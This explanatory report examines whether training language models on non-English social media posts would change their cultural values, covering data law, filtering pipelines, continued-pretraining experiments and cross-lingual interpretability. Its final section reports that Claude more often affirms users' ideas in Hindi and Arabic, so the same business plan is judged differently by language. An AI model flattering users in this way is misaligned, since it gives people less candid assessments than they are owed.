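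X has had more trouble with the regulator. In August 2024, after the DPC went to the Irish High Court (DPC, 2024), X agreed to stop training Grok on EU posts it had collected over the previous three months. It later made that commitment permanent, but this did not settle whether it could use other posts. In April 2025, the DPC opened an inquiry into whether X had lawfully used public posts to train Grok (*Data Protection Commission Announces commencement of inquiry into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2025). In the United States, X still trained Grok on users' posts by default in June 2026, according to Tech Times' *X Petitions FTC to End Twitter Privacy Order* (2026).

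A newer dispute concerns AI agents, which can collect text that nobody posted publicly. In November 2026, X confirmed that it had paused training on information that its agent, Grok Bot, had gathered about other people (EconoTimes, *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request*, citing Politico).

European law now restricts training on public posts but generally does not prevent it. In any case, most posts in Hindi, Arabic or Indonesian come from people outside the EU.

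### India and China

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act, as Parliament passed it in 2023, does not apply to personal data that people have made public themselves. The act gives the example of someone who reveals personal data on social media while blogging her views. If the young woman from Lucknow posted her question about engineering and film publicly, the act would give her no right to object to a company training on it. A student in Berlin who posted the same words in Hindi could object, because the European rules depend on where she is, not the language she writes in.

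China's Personal Information Protection Law is closer to the European approach. It lets companies use information that a person has made public, within a reasonable scope, unless that person refuses. Companies need consent if the use would greatly affect the person's rights.

Besides privacy law, copyright may limit who can train on posts, and a platform can use its terms of service to keep other companies out.

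### Developers without a platform

Anthropic and OpenAI do not own a large social network, so they have to license posts, scrape them or do without. Reddit has licensed its posts to Google and OpenAI. In June 2025 Reddit sued Anthropic, alleging that it had taken posts without a licence.

In its lawsuit, Reddit alleges that Anthropic ignored the site's robots.txt file and got around limits on automated access. It also says that Anthropic never connected to the tool that tells licensees when a user has deleted a post, according to The Decoder. As evidence that Anthropic valued the posts, Reddit cites a 2021 paper in which the company's researchers identified the forums with the best training data, including ones about gardening, history and relationship advice (Fortune, 2025).

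Reddit's lawsuit against Anthropic is unusual because it relies on claims such as breach of contract, unjust enrichment and trespass rather than copyright. Anthropic argued that these were really copyright claims and belonged in federal court. On 30 March 2026, a federal judge disagreed and sent the case back to a California state court. *State Tort and Contract Claims Not Preempted by Federal Copyright Act* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, notes that user agreements and technical safeguards can therefore be independent grounds for liability. The judge did not decide whether Anthropic had done what Reddit alleges.

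Scraping posts from a search engine instead may be no safer. Reddit also sued SerpApi, which sells a scraping tool, and the AI search company Perplexity over the scraping of Reddit content from Google's results. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), the court let most of the case proceed. The court found that tests designed to block bots can count as access controls under the law even if any human visitor can read the same text.

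Reddit is mostly in English, but a Hindi or Korean platform could write similar terms and sue on similar grounds in California. This weakens the second step of the claim about data exhaustion. In a shortage, the companies with the least text of their own would have the strongest reason to look for non-English posts, but they also have the hardest time getting such posts lawfully, while Meta can use them with or without a shortage.

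Microsoft is an intermediate case because it owns LinkedIn. Open Terms Archive's *LinkedIn shares data with Microsoft and its subsidiaries to train AI models* documents terms that allow LinkedIn to pass members' data to Microsoft for AI training. Microsoft AI reports that it pretrained MAI-Base-1 without data from Microsoft's products, except where users had opted in or existing agreements covered the use. The second exception could cover some LinkedIn text, but the company does not say whether it used any.

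### Who writes the posts

Even a complete copy of a country's public posts would be a poor substitute for a survey of its people. Survey organisations try to give each person equal weight, but in a collection of posts, people count in proportion to how much they post. On TikTok, a quarter of users post 98% of the videos, according to Educating Silicon.

An invented example shows what this can do to an average. Suppose that 60% of a country's people strongly want to make their parents proud, roughly the Indian figure in the World Values Survey. Suppose also that a quarter of the people write 98% of the posts, and that 42% of these frequent posters hold that view, compared with 66% of everyone else. The share of posts written by people who hold it would be:

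0.98 × 42% + 0.02 × 66% ≈ 42%

The posts would understate the view by 18 percentage points, almost half the gap between India and the United States on that question. A model could learn the posts perfectly and still shift less than the survey would suggest.

In 2019, the Pew Research Center measured a gap of this kind between Twitter users and the general public in the United States. It surveyed adults who used Twitter and, with their permission, looked at their accounts. The users were younger and better educated than the public, and more likely to be Democrats and to say that immigrants strengthen the country. A tenth of them wrote the great majority of the tweets.

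That study is old, and it covers one platform in one rich country. In places where fewer people are online, posters probably differ more from everyone else in age, income and education, and more of them live in cities. Their posts could lean in either direction. Young people in Delhi may be less deferential to their parents than villagers are, but an organised religious movement can also post far more than its share of the population would suggest. The lean may also differ by platform. Many people use LinkedIn to advance their careers, so their posts may not reflect what Indians in general think of a daughter who turns down engineering.

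Migration and shared languages make posts in a given language even less like a national survey. Arabic posts come from Cairo and Riyadh but also from Berlin and Detroit, and someone who moved to Germany as a child may describe quite different family expectations from those of her cousins in Egypt. Spanish has native speakers in some twenty countries. Many Indians post in English, so their views are already in English training data. Adding Hindi posts from a platform brings in the views of the Indians who chose to write in Hindi there.

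People also post differently from how they answer questionnaires. An interviewer asks everyone about God, but only some people bring God up online, and a family quarrel is more likely to produce a long thread than family agreement is. Training data drawn from such threads would contain disagreement more often than consensus.

### Spam, bots and censorship

Some posts don't express anyone's values. Educating Silicon cites an estimate that bots write about 25% of tweets. Posts written by chatbots have since become a further problem because they may carry over an earlier model's values.

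Spam can be very common in Chinese web text. Shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024, Tianle Cai, a doctoral student at Princeton, extracted the longest Chinese tokens from its vocabulary and found that most were phrases from pornography and gambling sites. Software builds such a vocabulary by merging sequences of characters that often occur together, so a long phrase gets its own token only if it is very frequent in the text used to build the vocabulary. The Chinese part of that text had evidently not been cleaned well enough to remove the spam.

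The finding is about the vocabulary, and OpenAI may have filtered the text it trained the model on more carefully than the text it used to build the vocabulary. Microsoft AI chose the same vocabulary for MAI-Base-1 in 2026 because it worked with the company's existing tools. Microsoft's model therefore has tokens for phrases that its adult-content filters should largely have kept out of its training text.

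Governments also add posts and have others removed. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts estimated in 2017 that people working for the Chinese government fabricated several hundred million social media posts a year, mostly to cheer for the country and change the subject. By the blog's figures, Weibo users write about 76 billion posts a year, so the fabricated posts would make up less than 1% of the total even if all of them were on Weibo.

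Deletion may matter more, because it can remove almost all of one side of an argument. People who expect deletion may also not write the post. A collection of Weibo posts would then overstate agreement with the government, and a developer could not correct this by filtering, because filtering cannot recover missing posts. Deletion probably affects family matters less than politics, so the same collection might be a fair guide to family arguments about careers but a bad one to views on free speech, an item on the Inglehart-Welzel map.

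### One post's path through the filters

Suppose the young woman asks her question in Hindi on a public forum and forty people reply. Microsoft AI describes how it processes web pages, and the figures for its own crawl show how likely her thread would be to end up in a model's training data.

| Step | Pages left (billions) | What the step removes |
|---|---|---|
| Crawling, text extraction and language detection | 1,200 | Formatting and menus |
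| Content filters | 794 | Adult material, piracy and blocked sites |
| Exact deduplication | 423 | Identical copies |
| Fuzzy deduplication | 190 | Lightly edited copies and templates |
| Quality scoring, English pages only | 4.6 of 73.4 | Low-scoring and badly formed text |

Microsoft's crawler obeys robots.txt, so it would skip the thread if the forum's file excluded it. If the crawler reaches the page, software extracts the text and labels its language, with a confidence score. Hindi in its own script is easy to recognise, but if half of the replies are in English or in Hindi typed with Latin letters, as is common online, the software may give the page the wrong label or a low score.

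The content filters then check for adult material and breaches of company policy, and drop every page from blocked sites. Microsoft also blocks sites where its staff found a lot of AI-generated text. A sincere thread that should pass on a respectable forum would probably fail on a site full of pirated films.

Exact deduplication deletes pages that are identical after the software converts them to lower case and trims the spaces. This removes almost half of what is left. Fuzzy deduplication then removes pages that are at least 80% similar by an approximate measure of shared text. Neither step will remove the thread unless another site has copied it. They can remove festival greetings, chain messages and slogans if each copy has its own page.

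Deduplication changes how heavily different people's views are represented in training data. If ten thousand accounts publish the same sermon on obedience to parents, only one copy may remain. This helps limit spam and coordinated propaganda, but it also discards the information that ten thousand people thought the sermon worth sharing.

After this step, 73.4 billion English pages and 116.5 billion pages in other languages remain. Microsoft scores the English pages on qualities such as educational value, factual accuracy, writing quality, information density and reasoning, and discards the lowest-scoring 70%. Further rules about word counts and punctuation leave 4.6 billion pages, or about 6% of the English pages. Microsoft prepares the non-English pages in a similar way but with "language-aware filtering and quality scoring", and does not give a cutoff for them.

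If Hindi threads passed filtering at the same rate as English ones, about one in sixteen would survive. Those threads would still have to pass a screen for personal information, which might remove any that give details about a named family. Microsoft then used only about 6% of its general multilingual text in the data mixture, so on these assumptions, a page left after deduplication has roughly a one in 260 chance of reaching the model.

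### Do the filters prefer formal writing?

Some filters built for English reject text in other languages regardless of its quality. Microsoft's rules follow those of Gopher, a DeepMind model from 2021. The original Gopher rules dropped any document that had fewer than 50 words or lacked common English words such as "the" and "with". A Hindi page would fail the second rule. Chinese has no spaces between words, so a program that counts words by their spaces would find only a few on a page, and the page could fail the 50-word minimum. Developers can fix this by adapting the rules to each language, as Microsoft says it does.

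The 50-word minimum especially affects social media because posts are short. Educating Silicon gives average lengths of 6 words for a tweet, 17.5 for a Facebook post and 38 for a Weibo post. Posts of these lengths would fail as separate documents. The young woman's thread would pass because a crawler treats the question and its forty replies as one page. A developer who licensed posts in bulk could also join them into conversations, which would favour people who get replies.

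A deeper problem with quality scores is that someone has to decide what good writing looks like. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Suchin Gururangan and colleagues tested a filter modelled on the one for GPT-3 on articles from American high school newspapers. The filter gave higher scores to newspapers from larger schools in richer, better-educated and more urban areas. The scores also did not match other signs of quality, such as whether a news source was factually reliable.

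All of that text was in English, so the study gives only a reason to suspect the same in Hindi or Arabic. Microsoft's criteria also suggest this, because a newspaper column about career choices will usually score higher on information density and writing quality than a thread of angry posts by older men. If filters do work this way in those languages, the added text would reflect a more educated and urban population than the posts it came from, in addition to the existing skew in who posts.

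However, formal writing is not necessarily Western in outlook. A well-argued Hindi essay on a child's duty to her parents could score higher on a quality filter than a rambling post in favour of film school. Filtering could narrow or widen the difference in values between Hindi and English text, depending on who writes the formal Hindi text, which a quality score does not measure.

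## Does changing the training text change a model's values?

If a company gets past the legal obstacles and the filters, a few per cent of its next model's training text might come from posts in Hindi or Arabic. The fourth step of the claim is that the model picks up the values in those posts during pretraining, so its default answers change. The cleanest test is to change only the training text and ask the same questions before and after. Several teams have done this, and new text can clearly change what a model expresses. The evidence is good for political opinions but much weaker for values such as religious faith or duty to parents, and all of it comes from models far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

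### Scripted news and a Llama model

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, ran the best-controlled of these experiments. They started with Llama 2, a 13-billion-parameter model from Meta that had seen very little Chinese text, and gave it continued pretraining, which is further text-prediction training of an existing model on a new collection. They made three versions, each with a different set of Chinese documents:

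- newspaper articles that the Chinese government had scripted
- other articles from state-controlled media, matched to the scripted ones by topic, year and length
- ordinary web pages of similar length, without any of the state news

The team saved a copy of each version after every 6,400 documents, up to 64,000, and gave every copy the same English instruction training so that it could answer questions. They asked the copies 144 questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and political system. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than the answer from a Llama 2 that had received only the instruction training. A score of 50% would mean no difference.

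After retraining on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. The other two collections also raised this rate, but by less. When the team asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, and so did the version trained on 64,000 web pages. The version trained on unscripted state news described a hybrid system, and the version trained on scripted news called China a democracy.

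This result is convincing because the articles were matched. All three collections were in Chinese, so language alone can't explain the differences between them. The scripted and unscripted articles also covered similar events in the same years and differed mainly in how they presented those events. The team repeated the experiment with the newer Llama 3.1.

However, scripted news is an extreme case. Waight and colleagues expect an institution to influence models most when it produces a lot of material, phrases its key ideas consistently, and writes in a language that is scarce in training data and mostly confined to one country. Hindi posts about careers meet the language condition fairly well, but their phrasing isn't consistent. Forty people replying to the young woman in Lucknow will use different phrases and may disagree about film school.

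State influence can still affect what people write about subjects close to family life. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes how the developer of a multilingual model filtered its Russian text, partly because a Russian law expanded in 2023 effectively makes it a crime to publicly contradict the state's position on LGBT rights. Whatever Russians think in private, Russian web pages are therefore disproportionately likely to give one view of homosexuality, which is an item on the Inglehart-Welzel map. Russian was also the largest of the 13 languages in the FineWeb2 sample, so adding more non-English text in general could add a lot of this material. If a model then gave more traditional answers, it would have learned them from what people are allowed to publish rather than from what they believe.

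### Posts compared with news

One study has directly compared social media with another source of training text. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) continued pretraining two 2019 models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six English collections of about the same size. Three contained news from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets, and three contained Reddit posts from left-leaning, right-leaning and non-political forums. The researchers first removed text that a classifier flagged as hateful.

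The researchers measured the effect with the political compass test, which uses responses to 62 statements to give a social score (liberal to conservative) and an economic score (left to right), each from −10 to 10. RoBERTa fills gaps in sentences, so the researchers had it complete "I ___ with this statement" and compared the probabilities of words such as "agree" and "oppose". GPT-2 wrote free responses to the statements, and a second model classified them as agreement or disagreement.

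Left-leaning text generally moved the models to the left, and right-leaning text moved them to the right. For RoBERTa, the average size of the change depended on the source:

| Added text | Change in social score | Change in economic score |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts | 1.60 | 0.61 |
| News articles | 0.64 | 0.90 |

These changes are modest on a 20-point scale. The largest that Feng and colleagues describe came from training RoBERTa on left-leaning Reddit posts, which moved its social score from 2.97 to −3.03. Training on more text or for more epochs did not push the model to either extreme. Text from after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017 mostly left the models further from the centre than earlier text did.

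The changes also affected how well the models detected hate speech. The team trained several versions of RoBERTa on this task with the same examples and settings. The version that had read left-leaning Reddit posts scored 89.8 on hate speech against Black people, compared with 88.0 for the version that had read right-leaning posts. On hate speech against white people, the first version scored lower, at 85.1 compared with 86.9.

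Posts moved RoBERTa's social score two and a half times as far as news did, while news moved its economic score further. The collections differed in topic as well as style, so the larger social change doesn't show that an informal style has more influence on values. Feng and colleagues suspect that news outlets write more about the economy, while political arguments online focus on controversial social issues. Matching posts and articles by topic, as Waight and colleagues matched their newspaper articles, might have closed much of the gap. The political forums were also chosen for their partisanship. A developer who licensed all of Reddit would get both sides, and some of the opposing effects would probably cancel out.

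The form of posts may still have an effect of its own. In the 2025 "brain rot" study, Shuo Xing and colleagues continued the pretraining of several models on English posts from X, comparing short, very popular posts with longer, less popular ones. As the share of short, popular posts rose, the models became worse at reasoning, and their answers to personality tests showed more signs of traits such as narcissism. The team did not measure cultural values, but if poor Hindi posts caused a similar decline, a model's survey answers might become more erratic, and a researcher who asked each question only once could mistake that for a change in values.

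### The same sentences in four languages

A Hindi post differs from an English one in language, and usually also in subject and its writer's background. To find out how much the language itself matters, Choenni, Lauscher and Shutova (2024) trained mT5, a multilingual model from Google, on sentences from Wikipedia, the Bible and the Quran, each translated into Farsi, Korean, Hindi and Russian. This let them vary language and content separately. They call the training fine-tuning, but it resembles small-scale continued pretraining because it used the same gap-filling task as the model's original pretraining.

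The team then tested the model on 237 items from the World Values Survey, rewritten as fill-in-the-blank sentences and translated into 13 languages. In one item, the blank could be filled with "important" or "unimportant" to describe doing interesting work. The team took the version to which the model assigned the higher probability as its answer.

After training on 2,000 sentences from Wikipedia or English news, 7% to 35% of the 237 answers in a given language changed. For the Bible and the Quran, the range was 9% to 43%, or roughly 20 to 100 answers.

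Much of this effect, which seems large for so little text, may have nothing to do with values. Training on Reuters, which the team had chosen as a politically neutral news source, tended to change more answers than training on the New Yorker or Fox News. On average, only 14% of the changes were unique to one of the four training languages. Many of the changes probably occurred where the model had given two options nearly the same probability, since almost any further training can reverse the order of such options.

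Training on the Quran changed mT5's answers in ways that are hard to explain as a simple transfer of values. The correlation between its German answers and Germany's survey results rose by an average of 0.18 across the four training languages, while the correlation between its Urdu answers and Pakistan's results fell by 0.08. If the model had absorbed a religious outlook from the text, the opposite changes would have been more likely.

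Choenni and colleagues also tried to trace the changes to individual sentences. They used TRAK, which estimates how much each training example contributed to a particular prediction, to find the 100 most influential sentences for each changed answer. When training in two languages produced the same change, fewer than 5% of the influential sentences were translations of each other. If the meaning of a verse had caused the change, the same verse should have appeared in both languages more often. They conclude that the meaning of the text might not be the main reason for the shifts. One sign that content did matter is that the three translated collections differed most in their effects on questions about religion.

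This appears to contradict the Llama experiment, where the content of the articles made a clear difference. The size and ability of the models may explain the conflict. Choenni and colleagues did most of their analysis on a version of mT5 with 0.3 billion parameters, whose answers correlated poorly with real people's even before the extra training. Such a model may not represent values well enough for new text to change them in a meaningful direction. Waight and colleagues used a model about 40 times as large that could answer in full sentences.

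Translated scripture also differs from what Hindi speakers write for one another. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) describes an experiment by Jinnai that comes closer to separating language from culture. Jinnai trained one model on English examples that reflected Japanese moral norms and another on Japanese examples that reflected Western norms. The model trained on English examples did better on a test of Japanese commonsense morality. Jinnai trained the models on preferences between answers, a form of post-training, so the result may not carry over to pretraining. If it does, English posts by young people in Delhi could change a model's career advice more than Hindi translations of American essays would.

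### Training aimed at cultural values

Czolgowski and Iyasele's own experiment tested whether a small amount of survey data could correct a model's picture of particular groups. They told three models to answer as members of 63 groups, defined by country, sex, age and education. The question was how important God is in their lives, on a scale from 1 to 10. They compared each model's answers with those of real respondents in the United States, China and Slovakia, which stood in for Poland. Their measure of mismatch was:

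distance = (1/9) × the sum, for k from 1 to 9, of |P(k) − M(k)|

P(k) is the share of people who answered k or lower, and M(k) is the share of the model's answers that are k or lower. If everyone in a group answered 10 and the model always answered 1, the distance would be 1. If the model always answered 9 instead, the distance would be 0.11.

On a survey question about God, the answers of Bielik, a Polish model with 11 billion parameters, were at a distance of 0.365 from those of American men aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education. Of these men, 37% answered 10, while the model answered 5 in 90% of runs. The team then trained Bielik on the answers that its five worst-matched groups had given to other survey questions. This training, which used fewer than 1,200 examples and 15 minutes on a single graphics processor, reduced the mismatch by 16.8%, and the model's answers improved for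 all five groups.

So training on text about other subjects can change how a model answers questions about religion. But the correction had a drawback. The groups the model matched worst had been American, and after the training they were elderly Chinese people. The American average on this question is 6.7 and the Chinese average is 2.8, so moving a model closer to the American average could easily move it further from the Chinese one.

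The experiment measured how well Bielik imitated people when instructed to, not what it would advise a user who had said nothing about her background. The training material was also unusually concentrated, because every example was an answer to a question about values. Social media posts rarely state their writers' values so directly.

Masoud, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Dataset Linguistic Structure in the Cultural Awareness*, used more ordinary text. They trained three small models of 3 to 7 billion parameters on Arabic, Chinese and Japanese text, with 9 to 13 collections per language. The Chinese collections included material from the social platforms Xiaohongshu, Douban and Zhihu. Each run used the same settings and at most 30,000 examples, and runs of the same model started from the same version. They then scored the models on tests of cultural knowledge, values and norms.

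The same text could raise one model's cultural scores and lower another's. Masoud and colleagues picked examples from COIG-PC, a Chinese collection, by measurable features such as variety of vocabulary. Compared with a random selection of the same size, these examples raised Llama's cultural scores by an average of 24% of the range of scores observed on each test and lowered Mistral's by 11%. The Chinese selections were small, and the researchers treat those results as exploratory, but no single feature of the text predicted the outcome across languages and models.

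This makes it hard to predict a shift from the content of posts alone. Even if a developer knew that its new Hindi text favoured obedience to parents, the effect could depend on what the model had already learned. The study also doesn't show which way any shift would go, because a model can score higher on these tests by knowing more about Arab or Japanese customs without changing its default advice.

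### Comparisons of finished models

It would be much easier to compare a Chinese model with an American one and attribute the differences to their training text. Several studies have found such differences. The most extensive, *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2026), asked 19 models to describe 3,991 politically relevant people in up to six languages. In a new conversation, each model then rated how positive its own description was. This avoids direct questions about opinions, to which models give unstable answers.

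Western models were relatively positive about people associated with human rights, equality and minority groups, and models from Arab countries were relatively negative about them. The language of the question also affected the answers. But American models differed clearly from one another, as did Chinese ones, although companies in one country draw on much of the same public text.

Buyl and colleagues write that a developer's region can affect its models through the choice of training data, the languages the models have to support, and the moderation rules that follow from local norms or law. They consider these influences hard to separate from outside the company. Post-training is another influence, since two companies with identical pretraining text could hire different people to write and rate example answers.

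Chinese law alone could produce some of the differences. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* describes regulations that require companies in China to restrict politically sensitive content. Waight and colleagues found DeepSeek-R1's answers more favourable to China than GPT-4o's on 99% of their prompts. Chinese training text could explain that result, but so could a company's efforts to comply with the regulations.

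*Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues, 2026) examined models' views on social questions rather than politicians. The team asked two American models, GPT-4.1 and Llama 3, and two Chinese models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5, whether they agreed with 281 statements from the debate site Kialo. For example, the American models generally supported banning unpaid internships, while the Chinese models tended to oppose it. When the team converted the answers into scores on Hofstede's cultural dimensions, the American and Chinese models differed in the same directions as people in the two countries.

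The method exaggerates the contrast between the two groups of models because, for this comparison, the researchers kept only the statements on which the groups had responded differently. If the groups had agreed on 240 statements and disagreed on 41, the result would be based only on the 41. The same four models had also helped decide which cultural dimension each statement measured and in which direction, though human checkers confirmed about 95% of a sample of the relevance labels.

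Fenech-Borg, Lekovic-Bojovic and colleagues (2025), in *The Cultural Gene of Large Language Models*, reported an even sharper contrast between GPT-4 and ERNIE Bot, a model from the Chinese company Baidu. GPT-4 scored 1.21 for individualism and −1.05 for power distance, while ERNIE Bot scored −0.89 and 0.76. They attribute these differences to the training text, but their design can't establish that. They asked each model 200 questions, once each, with a setting that makes answers vary from run to run. They also don't make clear which Chinese model they tested, because their description of the method names ERNIE Bot and Alibaba's Tongyi Qianwen only as examples of what they might have used.

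Other comparisons suggest the opposite. Czolgowski and Iyasele found that Qwen3-4B, a Chinese model, and Chinese respondents were the worst match of any model and country in their study, with a distance of 0.436. Earlier Qwen models had also fallen on the self-expression side of the cultural map. The models differ in too many other ways for these results, or Negru and colleagues' result, to show whether Chinese training text has an effect.

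A better comparison changes only the language of the question, so that the model, the company, its legal obligations and its general approach to post-training stay constant. Waight and colleagues did this with two GPT and two Claude models for 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its official language. The less press freedom a country had, the more favourable the models' answers about its government were in the local language compared with English. The pattern did not appear when the team asked about the United States or China instead.

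Training text is a plausible explanation, though post-training may also be less thorough in some languages. These models date from 2024 or earlier. The team has since repeated parts of the work with newer models, and co-author Messing reports that current models complete phrases from Chinese state media at substantially higher rates than the older ones. The text evidently still gets into the training data, although a model can memorise a phrase without adopting its point of view.

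### From 13 billion parameters to a trillion

A company would mix the new text into pretraining from the start, and none of the experiments above did that. In the Llama experiment, all 64 documents in each training batch were new Chinese text. If foreign posts made up 3% of a commercial mixture, a batch of 64 documents would contain about two, and the other 62 would mostly reinforce what the model had already learned. The Chinese documents also came at the end of training, and later training tends to overwrite what a model learned earlier. Waight and colleagues call this an important complication. For both reasons, their result probably overstates the effect of a given share of text.

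A commercial run would contain far more of the new text in absolute terms. If the first 6,400 articles averaged 1,000 tokens each, Llama's answers changed after 6.4 million tokens. Three per cent of a 30-trillion-token run like Microsoft's would be 900 billion tokens, about 140,000 times as much. Nobody has established whether the amount of text or its share of the training data matters more for a model's values.

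A source that is small overall can supply much of what a model reads on one subject, so its share of the whole mixture may not be the right figure. Waight and colleagues searched CulturaX, a public training collection, for passages from Chinese state media. Such passages appeared in 1.64% of its 189 million Chinese documents, but in between 3% and 24% of the documents that mentioned particular leaders or institutions. Only 12% of the matching pages came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would have removed few of them.

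Family advice might work the same way. Suppose foreign posts make up 2% of a 30-trillion-token mixture, and 1% of their tokens concern family decisions, compared with 0.1% of the tokens in the other text. The posts would then contribute 6 billion tokens on the subject and everything else about 29 billion, so 2% of the mixture would supply 17% of the text about family decisions. These proportions are invented, but they show why you can't tell from a table of languages and sources how strongly a model will respond on a particular question.

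A larger model could be more or less affected by a change in its training text. A small model has limited capacity, so it may blend everything it reads about parents and careers into a single tendency. A very large one can learn that advice in Hindi forums differs from advice in American magazines and keep the two apart, so its default advice might stay the same when the training text changes. Waight and colleagues' audits loosely support this idea. They compared models' answers to the same questions about China in Chinese and in English. The Chinese answer was more favourable in 73% of cases for GPT-3.5 and 84% for GPT-4o, and in 69% for Claude Sonnet and 88% for the larger Claude Opus. However, these models also differ in ways other than size.

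A direct test would be to train models from scratch on mixtures that differ only in their share of one language, then measure the models' values. Waight and colleagues call training many models on different mixtures "prohibitively expensive" and present their own method as an imperfect substitute. Foroutan and colleagues trained such models, varying the share of English, but did not measure their values. Giving those models a values questionnaire would be a cheap first step.

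It would not separate language from the other properties of social media posts. That would take a set of models with the same English text and equal amounts of different additions. If the first model received Hindi posts about family life by people in India, comparing it with each of the others would isolate one property:

| Text added to the comparison model | What the comparison would isolate |
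|---|---|
| English translations of the same posts | Language |
| Hindi newspaper columns about family life | Social media style |
| Hindi posts about phones and cricket | Topic |
| Hindi translations of American posts about family life | The writers' culture |
| More of the existing English text | The combined effect of the posts |

The comparisons would be imperfect, since translation can flatten a writer's tone and newspaper columnists differ from forum users in more than style. A small version of the experiment would be affordable. Training six models with 3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each would take about 10²² operations in total, or 1/46,000 of the computation in a frontier training run in 2025. But models of this size may answer questions about values almost as erratically as mT5 did, so the researchers would need many wordings of each question, and several training runs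 per mixture, to tell a real shift from noise.

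## Would a shift appear in every language or only in some?

Suppose a developer adds a large collection of Hindi posts whose writers mostly favour obedience to parents, and the model picks up that preference. The young woman in Lucknow might then get more conservative career advice in Hindi but the same advice as before in English. Or the advice might change in both languages, and a student in Ohio would get more conservative advice too.

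A shift in every language would support a stronger claim about data exhaustion, because foreign posts would then matter to people who never read them. Most of the evidence on whether a shift would spread this far is indirect. It comes from researchers who looked inside models and from studies that asked a finished model the same question in several languages.

### Two routes from a Hindi post to an answer

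Researchers describe a model's internal activity in terms of features, which are patterns of numbers that appear when the text concerns a particular thing. Some features respond to one language, for example to Hindi grammar or script. Others respond to an idea, such as a parent or a request for advice, in whatever language it appears.

Training on Hindi posts could change a model in two ways. The model might learn to mention parents' sacrifices when the text is in Hindi and the topic is a career. An English question would not activate the Hindi feature, so English answers would not change. Alternatively, training might strengthen a link between the model's general concepts of a career choice and of duty to parents. An English question about a career choice also activates those concepts, so the change would carry over.

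Pretraining teaches a model to predict text, so if Hindi and English writers disagree about parents, a model with enough capacity and Hindi examples should learn to keep their views separate. Posts with a very distinctive outlook may therefore influence the model only in their own language, though no experiment has tested this for family values.

The same posts would also have very different weight under the two routes. Suppose a model's training text contains 30 trillion tokens, of which 55 billion are Hindi, and the developer adds 100 billion tokens of Hindi posts. The posts then make up 65% of the Hindi text but only 0.3% of all the training text. If the model keeps what it learns from Hindi separate, the posts compete mainly with other Hindi text and could change its Hindi answers a lot. If it pools what it learns from all languages, they compete with all its other training text about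 families, and the change would probably be small in every language.

### What researchers have found inside models

The best-known early evidence is *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024), by Chris Wendler, Veniamin Veselovsky and colleagues. They gave Llama 2 tasks with one-word answers, such as translating the French word for "flower" into Chinese, and calculated the model's token probabilities after every layer. The early layers produced nothing meaningful. In the middle layers, the English word for the right concept was more probable than the Chinese one. The Chinese word became more probable only near the final layer.

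Wendler and colleagues suggest that Llama 2's middle layers hold concepts that belong to no single language but lie closer to English than to other languages. They did not conclude that the model writes an English answer and then translates it. Llama 2 was trained on overwhelmingly English text, so the result might have applied only to models trained that way. In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think in English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) found a similar bias toward English in several newer open models. They also steered the models by adding a pattern to the models' internal numbers, and patterns computed from English text worked better than patterns computed from text in the language of the question.

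*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The same features for smallness and for opposites were active in all three languages, while separate features determined the language of the answer. Replacing the features for "small" with those for "hot" made the model name the opposite of "hot" in each language. The proportion of features shared between languages was also more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. If that trend has continued, a change to a shared concept would affect more languages in today's models than in older ones.

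People in Paris and Beijing agree on the opposite of "small" but have different opinions about obedience. A model can use the same concept of a parent in Hindi and English and still give different advice in each, because it can combine that concept with a feature for the language. Models' political answers already differ by language. Waight and colleagues found that models described governments with little press freedom more favourably in the local language than in English, so shared concepts evidently do not make a model take the same position in every language.

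The direction that Veselovsky and colleagues added to Gemma 2 to make its answers more local was much the same across all the non-English languages they examined. Gemma 2 therefore seems to have a general mechanism for answering as a local person would, and extra Hindi posts might not change how readily the model uses it.

When Choenni and colleagues trained mT5 on text in four languages, its survey answers also changed in other languages, such as German and Urdu. The changes did not clearly follow the meaning of the text, so the experiment is decent evidence that training in one language can change answers in another, but weak evidence that it transfers the values expressed in the text.

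### Claude in twenty languages

Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (July 2026) provides the most detailed evidence from real conversations. It starts with 3,307 values that Huang, Durmus and colleagues identified in the replies of Claude 3 and 3.5 for *Values in the Wild* (2025). The researchers grouped similar values by hand into 339 broader ones, such as accuracy, encouragement and harm reduction.

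They then sampled 309,815 Claude.ai conversations in which users had set Claude a subjective task. The sample was split evenly across three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and the site's 20 most common languages, with roughly 5,000 conversations for each combination of model and language. All took place within two weeks in May 2026, according to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*. Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked each of the 339 values as present or absent in every conversation.

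People who write in Hindi may bring different problems to Claude than people who write in Russian, so the researchers controlled statistically for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed. They compressed the remaining variation between replies into four axes based on which values tended to appear together, much as the Inglehart-Welzel map compresses ten survey items into two axes. The four axes capture only 15% of that variation.

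| Axis | Languages nearest the first end | Languages nearest the second end |
|---|---|---|
| Deference to caution | Arabic | English |
| Warmth to rigour | Hindi, Arabic | English, Russian |
| Depth to brevity | English | Arabic |
| Candour to execution | Dutch | Indonesian |

Claude's responses differed most between languages on warmth and rigour, followed by candour and execution. In Hindi and Arabic, Claude used more polite language and humour and more often affirmed the user's ideas. In English and Russian, it more often challenged assumptions, corrected details and asked for evidence. Anthropic gives the example of two people who submit the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and come away with different impressions of how good it is.

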